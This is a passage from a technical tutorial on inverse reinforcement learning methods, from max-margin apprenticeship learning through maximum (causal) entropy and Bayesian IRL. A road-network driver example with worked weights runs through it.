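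The experiments were small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's reimplementation of the work, describes the set-ups. In the first, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the lower-left square to the upper-right one, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces a true reward from the paper that is non-zero in a single square, along with inferred rewards that become simpler as λ increases. Shaz-5's run on the grid gave a reward close to the true one. The second task was mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with 26 bell-shaped functions as features. The third was a continuous version of the grid. The demonstrations in these tasks were optimal, as the method assumes, so the experiments don't show how well the programs work on a person's driving.

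### Two answers for the steady driver

For the steady driver, the summed margin is w₂. If neither weight can exceed 1, the largest possible w₂ is 1, and the condition w₂ ≤ w₁ then forces w₁ to be 1. The program returns (1, 1), which means the driver values ten minutes at $1.

With these weights, the margin at A is 1 but the margin at S is 0, so SABG and SBG are tied, and a car that plans with them might take SBG, which the driver never does. The objective adds up the margins, so a large one at A can make up for none at S. The size penalty doesn't help, because it changes the objective to w₂ − λ(w₁ + w₂), for which the best weights are still (1, 1) if λ is below 0.5 and (0, 0) if it is above. The answer also depends on the units. If the observer counts tolls in units of two dollars, the bound limits w₂ to 0.5 per dollar, and every w₁ from 0.5 to 1 is equally good, which again gives the whole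 range from $1 to $2.

Another reasonable rule is to make the smallest margin as large as possible. If the weights have to sum to 1, the best choice makes the two margins equal:

w₁ − w₂ = 2w₂ − w₁

This gives (0.6, 0.4), with a margin of 0.2 at both junctions, and ten minutes is now worth $1.50.

Both pairs of weights fit the log perfectly, so the result depended on the tie-breaking rule. If the toll from A to B rises from $1 to $1.25, the weights (1, 1) predict that the driver will switch to SBG, while (0.6, 0.4) predict no change. The log gives no reason to prefer either prediction. *Offline Inverse RL* describes margin rules as ways to select one reward from the many compatible with the demonstrations, and says that some recent theoretical work computes the whole set instead.

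The margin idea is still in use. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a version that requires the demonstrator's action to beat each alternative by at least 1, but allows shortfalls with a penalty. It minimizes half the sum of the squared weights plus C times the total shortfall. For the steady driver, any C of 8 or more gives weights of (3, 2), which again value ten minutes at $1.50. With C = 1, the penalty is so small that the best weights are (0.2, 0.6), which make SBG the best route. Some allowance for shortfalls is necessary when the demonstrator occasionally makes mistakes, but too much allowance can produce weights that don't fit the data.

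### Abbeel and Ng: match the features, not the weights

If the aim is to act as well as the demonstrator, it may not matter which of the compatible rewards is the true one. Abbeel and Ng based their apprenticeship learning algorithm on this observation. The algorithm requires the dynamics, the features, the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E and a planner that finds the best policy for any given weights.

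1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

There are two ways to carry out step 2. The max-margin form solves

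maximise t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squares. The limit on length makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one. It is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it separates two classes of points, with μ_E as the only member of one class. The margin t equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that a mixture of the policies found so far can reach.

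The projection form avoids the quadratic program. It tracks one mixture, with feature expectations μ̄. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ in a straight line towards that policy's feature expectations and stops at the point closest to μ_E. The next weights are μ_E − μ̄, and t is the length of that difference.

For example, the varying driver has μ_E = (3.0, 1.2). Time and tolls are costs, so the signs are reversed and the weights are μ̄ − μ_E. The projection form starts from SAG and proceeds as follows.

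| Round | Weights (time, toll) | t | Best route for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1.8) | 2.06 | SBG |
| 2 | (0.14, 0.09) | 0.17 | SABG |
| 3 | (0.08, −0.04) | 0.09 | SAG |

The projection form continues from here, and the distance keeps shrinking. The max-margin form finds the same routes in the first two rounds and has all three by round 3. Mixing them in the driver's proportions reproduces the driver's totals exactly, so t is zero and the max-margin form stops. To follow such a mixture, the car draws a route at random at the start of each trip and keeps to it.

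The weights in the table are poor estimates of what the driver wants. The round 1 weights would suit someone who enjoys long journeys, and the round 3 weights someone who enjoys paying tolls. Each round's weights give only the direction in which the current mixture still differs from the driver's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

What they guarantee is performance. Suppose the learned policy π has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's, and the true weights w have length at most 1. Then the difference in value is

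|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The proof doesn't require knowing w, so the result holds for all weights of that size. In round 2, for example, the current mixture takes SAG on 43% of days and SBG on 57%. It never uses the driver's favourite route, yet its average totals are within 0.17 of the driver's. For someone who values ten minutes at $1.50, following the mixture would cost 30 cents more per trip than following the driver's own habits. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

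A designer who doesn't want a random mixture can choose a single policy from the list. At least one of them does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, and the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that both forms stop after a number of rounds proportional, at most, to

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

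and that the following number of trajectories m is enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

This number is very conservative. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible total, and a 95% chance of success, it comes to about 400,000 trajectories.

### Gridworld and driving results

In practice, far fewer trajectories were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 blocks, each with a 10% chance of carrying a reward. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, and it needed fewer still when told which blocks had rewards. The two forms of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead.

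Three simple kinds of cloning did worse than IRL. One copied the demonstrator's action in states it had seen and moved at random elsewhere, so it needed many more trajectories. The other two used a single rule for each block, either the most common action or the observed mix of actions, which was too coarse to ever reach the demonstrator's level. The comparison favours IRL because its planner knew the exact dynamics.

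In the driving experiment, one of the authors demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. The car travelled on a three-lane highway, moving faster than all the others, and could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the experimenters picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the results for "nice" driving, which avoids collisions and prefers lanes further to the right, and for "nasty" driving, which hits as many cars as possible. The percentages are shares of time.

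| Style | | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% |
| | Learned policy | 0.01% | 9% | 23% | 60% |
| | Weight | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 11.7% | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| | Learned policy | 13.3% | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| | Weight | 0.234 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm reproduced every style, but only by eye and by comparing features, because no one had written down a true reward. Most of the weights make intuitive sense, such as the opposite signs for collisions. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, and those two weights are almost identical. Someone using the weights to explain the driver's preferences, rather than just to reproduce the driving, would have missed this one.

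### Maximum margin planning: many maps and a graded margin

A robot that crosses open country faces a new map on every trip, so it needs one set of weights that works on all of them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches feature totals within a single MDP. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) uses demonstrations from several maps, with different starts and goals, to learn weights for maps the robot has not seen.

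They also changed the margin so that the more a route differs from the demonstrator's, the worse it has to be. The designer chooses a loss function to measure the difference, and the program searches for the smallest weights under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by at least that alternative's loss. As in Dong's version, violations are allowed but penalized.

The fitted weights depend on the loss function. Ratliff and colleagues suggest a loss that counts the places the planned route visits and the demonstrator's does not. In the road network, this count is zero for both SAG and SBG because the demonstrator's route, SABG, passes through every place. No margin is required, so the smallest weights are (0, 0). If the loss instead counts roads the demonstrator did not use, each alternative has a loss of 1, because SAG uses the road from A to G and SBG uses the road from S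 to B. The smallest weights are then (3, 2).

General-purpose quadratic solvers cannot handle large maps, so Ratliff and colleagues replaced them with a loop around an ordinary route planner. In each round, the algorithm adds a bonus equal to the loss to the reward for steps the demonstrator avoided, and the planner finds the best route on this altered map. The algorithm then compares that route's features with those of the demonstrator's route, adjusts the weights to make the demonstrator's route more attractive, and shrinks the weights slightly. If the demonstrated route is the best one even with the bonuses, it will beat the alternatives by a wider margin without them. With a small fixed step size, the weights quickly get close to the best ones but may never settle on them, while steps that shrink over time make the weights converge fully but more slowly. Designers can also add what they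 already know, for instance that one kind of terrain must carry at least twice the penalty of another.

In one test, which used features from a satellite image, a single demonstrated path along a road trained the planner to follow roads in another part of the map, and a single path through woodland trained it to stay hidden among trees. In another, which used laser scans from a helicopter, the learned routes kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. Ratliff and colleagues compared this with a clone that predicted the next move from local features. Its predictions were right 70 to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the demonstrations poorly, as one would expect when errors compound. They also had a person label regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost map looked right but led to much worse routes than the learned one, so looking right is weak evidence that a cost map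 will produce good routes.

Ratliff and colleagues use the weights to reproduce routes on new maps, without assuming that the demonstrator has a true reward, so the weights should be judged by the routes they produce. The method therefore suits robot navigation well but is less suited to estimating how much a driver would pay to save ten minutes.

### MWAL: when the signs of the weights are known

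Matching feature expectations has a drawback: the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a way to do better when the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, and they look for the policy that solves

v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

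This describes a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make it perform worst relative to the demonstrator. The learner can guarantee a value of at least zero by copying the demonstrator. If it can improve on every feature at once, the game's value, v*, is positive, and the learned policy is better than the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are.

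A car can improve on the varying driver in this way. Suppose it takes SABG on 93.3% of days and SAG on the rest. Its average totals are (2.93, 1.13), compared with (3.0, 1.2) for the driver. It saves 40 seconds and about 7 cents a trip, which is an improvement for anyone who dislikes both delays and tolls. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would reproduce the driver's less efficient mixture. For the steady driver, v* is zero, because no mixture of routes is better than (3, 1) in both totals.

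To solve the game, Syed and Schapire use an algorithm called MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning). All features start with equal weights. In each round, a planner finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger the worse the policy did on that feature compared with the demonstrator. The result is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. With k features, the number of rounds grows with log k instead of k log k, so far fewer rounds are needed when k is large.

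MWAL's weights describe the demonstrator even less well than Abbeel and Ng's. For the varying driver, the opponent's best choice is (2/3, 1/3), or $2 for ten minutes. The opponent chooses these weights because they leave the car the least room for improvement, which has nothing to do with how the driver feels about time.

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator, where the good features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

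| Demonstrator | | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Syed and Schapire also ran MWAL with no demonstrator, by setting μ_E to zero. The car again drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, as it had after watching the bad driver, so the bad driver's demonstrations had contributed nothing. All of the good behaviour came from the designer's statement of which features were good. A wrong statement would have just as much influence. If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, they recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero,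 and MWAL goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turns the game into a single linear program, LPAL. Its unknowns are the expected discounted numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. In the road network, these are the shares of days on which the car uses each road. The car must leave each junction as often as it enters it. Subject to that constraint, the program maximises the smallest improvement over the demonstrator on any feature. Dividing the count for each action by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action, so the result is an ordinary policy and there is no need to draw a route at random in advance. In the example, the car always goes from S to A and then continues to B with probability 0.933.

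LPAL was much faster than MWAL. On a 48 × 48 grid with a separate feature for every cell, LPAL got within 5% of the demonstrator's value in 11 seconds, while the faster of two standard versions of MWAL took 1,402 seconds. But LPAL did worse than MWAL when the demonstrator was excellent on one feature and mediocre on the others. Syed and colleagues tested the learned policies on 10,000 randomly chosen sets of true weights. With a demonstrator who cared only about speed, MWAL's policy averaged 9.83, LPAL's 8.84 and the demonstrator's own 8.25.

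That demonstrator already drove at top speed, so no policy could improve on every feature and v* was zero. Many policies reach zero, including the demonstrator's own and others that are just as fast with fewer crashes, and LPAL does not distinguish between them. Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for large problems and MWAL when the demonstrator may be far from optimal. Later work has sought faster solvers. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) keeps the linear reward and uses random sampling to handle MDPs too large for these programs.

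## Fitting the weights when the demonstrator is assumed to choose with some randomness

The varying driver takes SAG on 20% of days, SABG on 60% and SBG on 20%, but all three routes are optimal only if every weight is zero. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can copy this driver with a random mixture of routes, but the weights it finds don't explain why the driver varies. Explaining that requires a model in which the driver is more likely to choose better routes but can still choose worse ones.

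### Maximum entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and added a rule for choosing among the ways to match them, of which there are usually many. For example, if a second free road from B to G took the same time as the first, any split of trips between the two roads would give the same averages (3.0, 1.2).

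The rule is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among the distributions that fit the data, it selects the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming anything the data don't require. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the example, the rule splits the trips through B evenly between the two roads.

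Let f(τ) be the feature totals of trajectory τ and μ̂ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = μ̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1

To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and λ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ))

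The multipliers θ act as reward weights, although the original problem did not include a reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. In the road network, time and tolls are costs, so θ = −w.

The multipliers that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the recorded trajectories most likely. The average log-likelihood of a trajectory is θ · μ̂ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own feature expectation, so

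gradient = μ̂ − E[f(τ)] under the model

The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero exactly when the model's expected feature counts match those in the demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee then applies. With deterministic dynamics, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent leads to the best weights.

A city has far too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's feature expectations one state at a time:

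1. Start with any weights, such as zero.
2. Working backwards from the destination, add up exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from each state.
3. Divide each action's part of that sum by the state's total. This gives the probability of the action.
4. Working forwards from the start, find how often the model visits each state, and use these frequencies to add up the expected features.
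5. Change each weight in proportion to the demonstrator's total minus the model's, and go back to step 2 until the two match.

### Fitting the varying driver

With zero weights, the model predicts that the driver will take each route on a third of days, averaging 3 units of time and $1.33 in tolls. The driver actually averages 3 units and $1.20. The times already match, so the first step raises only the toll weight. The table shows the result for a step size of 1.

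| | w₁ | w₂ | SAG | SABG | SBG | Expected time | Expected toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| After one step | 0 | 0.13 | 26% | 34% | 39% | 3.13 | 1.13 |
| Solution | 3.30 | 2.20 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 1.20 |

With the higher toll weight, the model predicts too many trips on the slow free road. The second step therefore raises the time weight and reverses half of the increase in the toll weight.

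In a network this small, we can also find the solution directly. The driver takes SABG three times as often as either alternative, so its reward must be higher than each of theirs by ln 3:

2w₂ − w₁ = ln 3 and w₁ − w₂ = ln 3

Solving these equations gives w₁ = 3 ln 3 and w₂ = 2 ln 3, so ten minutes are worth $1.50. The left-hand sides are the two margins from Ng and Russell's linear programs. Optimality required only that the margins not be negative, whereas here the choice frequencies determine their values.

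A short record may have no best-fitting weights. The five-day log has two trips by SAG, three by SABG and none by SBG, but no finite weights give a route zero probability. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as both weights grow, while the implied value of ten minutes approaches $2. The steady driver, who never varies the route, causes the same problem. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, and the training method that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

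The fitted weights also depend on how many routes the map contains. With the second road from B to G, the same averages of (3.0, 1.2) give w = (2.60, 1.50), or $1.73 for ten minutes. The weights change because there are now two copies of SABG and two of SBG, but the single SAG must still get 20% of trips. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to count two nearly identical roads as separate options.

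### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks. The map had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between them as actions. The 22 features counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns of each kind. Each destination defined its own MDP, but all the MDPs shared one set of weights. The team discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, trained on 20% of the rest, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. To save computation, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

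| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the true route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| The same weights, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, although predicting the fastest route already matched 72% of the distance. Its gain was larger in the probability it gave the true route, which was typically nearly three times what the junction-by-junction model gave (a difference of 1.06 in average log probability). Maximum margin planning gives no probabilities. With probabilities, an observer can also use Bayes' theorem to guess a driver's destination halfway through a trip, since a taxi heading west is probably not going to the east side of town.

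The junction-by-junction model gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, where the value assumes the best possible choices afterwards. At zero weights, all three routes are equally good, but the model picks each option with 50% probability at S and again at A, so SBG gets 50% of trips and the other two routes get 25% each. This effect, called label bias, lowers the probability of routes that pass through many junctions and can make the best route less likely than a worse one.

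### Random dynamics and causal entropy

So far, every action has led to a known state. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of each transition, assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The backward pass then averages the exponentials over the possible next states, which favours risky actions over safe ones with the same expected value.

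Suppose one road leaves the driver with a remaining reward of −3 for certain, and another leaves −1 or −5 with equal chances. Both average −3, but the average of e⁻¹ and e⁻⁵ is 0.187, while e⁻³ is only 0.050, so the model predicts that the driver will take the second road 79% of the time. An observer who fitted this model to a driver who used the two roads equally often would wrongly infer that the driver disliked something about the second road.

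Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a whole trajectory into a part from the agent's choice of actions and a part from the environment's random transitions. Maximising the total is a problem because it favours actions simply for having uncertain outcomes.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the first part. Causal entropy is the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knows when choosing it:

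H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

A driver can't choose a road because of a traffic jam that has not formed yet, so the model must not use later states to explain earlier actions. Maximising causal entropy under the same feature constraints gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ)

In ordinary planning, V(s) is the largest of the action values. Here the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, and it approaches the maximum as σ goes to zero. The first equation averages over random outcomes as usual, so the gamble and the certain −3 now each have a probability of 50%.

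For the varying driver, σ = 1 and the calculation runs backwards from G. Only one road leaves B, so V(B) = −3.30. At A, the direct road is worth −9.89 and the road to B is worth −8.79. The difference is ln 3, so the driver continues to B with probability 0.75, and V(A) = −8.50. At S, going to A is worth −3.30 − 8.50 = −11.80 and going to B is worth −13.18. The difference is ln 4, so the driver goes to A with probability 0.8. Both probabilities match those in the driver's log. With deterministic dynamics, the transitions add no entropy, so the causal entropy method and the 2008 method give the same fit.

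V(A) is higher than the value of either road because the model counts the entropy of the driver's choice as a benefit. It adds this entropy, 0.56, to the average value of the driver's choices at A, which is −9.06.

Ziebart and colleagues proved that, among predictors that use only past information, this policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviour with the given feature expectations. They also tested it on hovering a simulated helicopter, with five demonstration flights from a deliberately noisy controller. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller, because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The controller learned with causal entropy always did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often did better.

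### Economists' explanation of the randomness

John Rust's 1987 dynamic discrete choice model leads to the same formulas without assuming that anyone chooses at random. As Rawat and Rust explain, the people in these models always choose optimally, but for reasons the observer can't fully see. Before each choice, the driver learns a preference shock ε(a) for every available road. One morning, the shock might come from having to drop off a child near B. The driver then takes the road with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

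Rust assumed that the shocks are independent from one choice to the next and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and scale σ. The probability that a given road is best is then exactly the softmax formula, which is the third soft Bellman equation. The average value of the best road is σ log Σ exp(Q/σ), which is the second. Economists use the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience, because normally distributed shocks give no such closed formulas.

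On this account, the 0.56 that looked like a taste for randomness at A is the average benefit of choosing with the day's circumstances in mind. We can't tell from the log which account is right, but they can lead to opposite advice. If the other routes were mistakes, the driver would save 20 cents a day by always taking SABG. If the driver had good reasons for them, always taking SABG would lower the expected value from V(S) = −11.57 to −12.08, a loss of 0.51, or 23 cents a day at 2.20 units per dollar. Neither account covers systematic errors, such as always underestimating how long a road takes.

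Rust's estimation method also resembles maximum entropy IRL. An outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for every trial set of weights. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. They first estimate the choice probabilities directly from the log, as behavioral cloning does. If the reward is linear, they then calculate just once the future features that each action leads to, and a simple softmax fit gives the weights. But chance patterns in a short log distort the first estimate and therefore the weights.

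### Maximum likelihood, min-max and cloning

Maximum-likelihood IRL assumes a softmax policy and looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Arora and Doshi describe a 2011 version by Babes-Vroman and colleagues that uses gradient ascent and may stop at a local maximum. Causal entropy IRL can instead be written as a min-max problem. For each candidate reward, it computes how much the best possible policy outperforms the demonstrator when the policy's entropy is added to its score, then selects the reward with the smallest gap.

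Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out when the two approaches agree. In a task with a fixed start, every recorded trajectory satisfies

−σ Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = [V(s₀) − Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − E V(sₜ₊₁)]

where π and V are the soft-optimal policy and values for the reward R. The left side is the trajectory's loss under maximum likelihood, and the first bracket on the right is its min-max loss. The last sum measures luck, or how much better the states that followed were than the average outcome of the actions taken.

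With deterministic dynamics there is no luck, so the two methods have the same solution. For a trip by SABG, the bracket is −11.57 + 12.08 = 0.51, which equals −log 0.6. With random dynamics, luck averages out to zero over unlimited data, so the methods agree again. But in a finite record the demonstrator may have been lucky or unlucky, so the methods can give different answers. The min-max problem is still convex in that case, so it has no false minima, while the maximum likelihood problem generally stops being convex.

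The second equivalence concerns cloning. Take any policy π and define a reward from it:

R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s)

In the last state of a task, V = σ log Σ π(a | s) = σ log 1 = 0. The state before it then has no future value to add, so its V is also zero, and the same argument applies to each earlier state. Because V is zero everywhere, the soft-optimal policy for this reward is π itself, and the luck term is zero even if the dynamics are random. Cloning over a set of policies is therefore exactly the same problem as min-max IRL over the logarithms of those policies, for any amount of data.

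For the varying driver, the log-policy reward is −0.22 for S to A, −1.61 for S to B, −0.29 for A to B, −1.39 for A to G, and 0 for B to G. This reward assigns values to roads rather than to minutes and dollars, so a planner using it would handle the roadworks as badly as the clone.

### How fast the weights improve with data

For rewards that are linear in the features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the error of the min-max estimate shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the learned one, which captures how poorly one distribution predicts data from another. They also measure it by the squared error in the weights, with more emphasis on directions that change behaviour more.

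If the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some weights, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) by classical large-sample theory. For the varying driver, that is 0.01 after 100 trips and 0.001 after 1,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem gives a bound of the same order that holds with high probability once n exceeds a threshold.

Because squared error shrinks as 1/n, the error in each weight shrinks only as 1/√n. After 100 trips, the standard errors would be about 0.63 for w₁ = 3.30 and 0.41 for w₂ = 2.20. The two errors are strongly correlated, however, so the standard error of the ratio w₁/w₂ is only about 7 cents on $1.50. Raising both weights in proportion makes the driver more consistent without changing the trade-off between time and money, and trip frequencies determine consistency much less precisely than the trade-off.

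Earlier results on recovering the weights required the data to cover all states. The new theorem instead requires the features to be distinguishable, meaning that any change in the weights changes behaviour. It also allows for a wrong model, such as when the driver likes a bakery that is not among the features. In that case, the divergence is at most a constant multiple of the divergence under the best possible weights, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n.

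They also proved that, with deterministic dynamics and a correct model, no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors, even when given the approximate true weights. With random dynamics, the min-max estimate may need more data than the theoretical minimum. Maximum likelihood might need only that minimum, but its false peaks may make the best weights hard to find. Whether any practical algorithm can avoid both problems is still open. The paper contains only theory, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters in applications.

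Foster and colleagues had already shown a d/n rate for cloning when the policy is log-linear in d features, so the better method depends on which model is simpler. IRL is better if a few reward weights explain behaviour that would take a complicated policy to describe, while cloning is better if the policy has a simple form but no reward in the chosen set would produce it.

### Bayesian IRL

All these methods return a single set of weights, even if the log has only five trips. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability for every candidate reward. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state where its action sometimes keeps it there and sometimes moves it to one of two other states. The agent may value any of the three states, and a single answer would hide that uncertainty.

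Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of a reward R after seeing the data D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The likelihood P(D | R) is a product over the recorded actions. Each factor is exp(αQ*(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions available in that state. A higher α means more confidence that the demonstrator chooses well. Q* is the ordinary action value, which assumes optimal choices later, so this is the junction-by-junction model from the taxi experiment. It treats variation as error that the demonstrator doesn't anticipate. For the varying driver, the result differs little from the soft version. With α = 1, the best fit to the 20/60/20 split is w = (3.87, 2.48), or $1.56 for ten minutes.

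The prior P(R) is the observer's belief about the reward before seeing any data. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have almost no reward, and a Beta prior when a few goal states have much higher rewards than the rest. For adventure games, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. They also showed that if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The program's penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to assuming that most rewards are small.

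A formula for the posterior's mean is rarely available, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples. It takes a random walk through a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Propose a neighbouring reward function.
2. Check whether the current best policy is still optimal for it, and if not, repair the policy with a few steps of planning.
3. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. Move if the new one is more probable; otherwise move with a probability equal to their ratio.

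After enough steps, the walk visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of these probabilities, so it never needs the total over all rewards, which is hard to compute. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's and led to better policies. The demonstrators in those tests were deliberately imperfect, which Ng and Russell's method does not allow for.

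Suppose the varying driver makes five trips, one by SAG, three by SABG and one by SBG. Under the maximum entropy model, the weights (3 ln 3, 2 ln 3) give the trips, in their recorded order, a probability of 0.2 × 0.6³ × 0.2 = 0.00864. Zero weights, which describe a driver who doesn't care about time or tolls, give (1/3)⁵ = 0.00412. The record is therefore only 2.1 times as probable under the first weights as under zero weights. If those were the only two candidates and equally plausible beforehand, their posterior probabilities would be 68% and 32%.

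A maximum-likelihood fit would return the first pair of weights and, for the roadworks between A and B, predict one trip in 487 by SABG. Averaging over the posterior combines this with the one in three implied by zero weights and gives about one in nine. After 100 trips in the same proportions, the first pair is about 2.8 million times as likely as zero weights, so the maximum-likelihood and posterior predictions are almost the same. A real posterior covers a continuous range of weights, but its predictions are also less extreme when there is little data.

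A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for that mean reward. A designer worried about bad outcomes can instead choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable plausible rewards, but this requires the full posterior.

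### Sampling values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk has to redo some planning whenever a proposed reward changes the best policy, which limits it to small problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples optimal action values instead. In a discounted MDP, each set of optimal action values corresponds to exactly one reward function, and finding it takes a single step:

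R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

In the road network, where γ = 1, going from S to A has an optimal value of −12.08, and the best action at A has a value of −8.79. The difference, −3.30 allowing for rounding, is the reward for the road from S to A, which takes ten minutes and has no toll. Computing values from rewards, by contrast, requires solving the whole planning problem.

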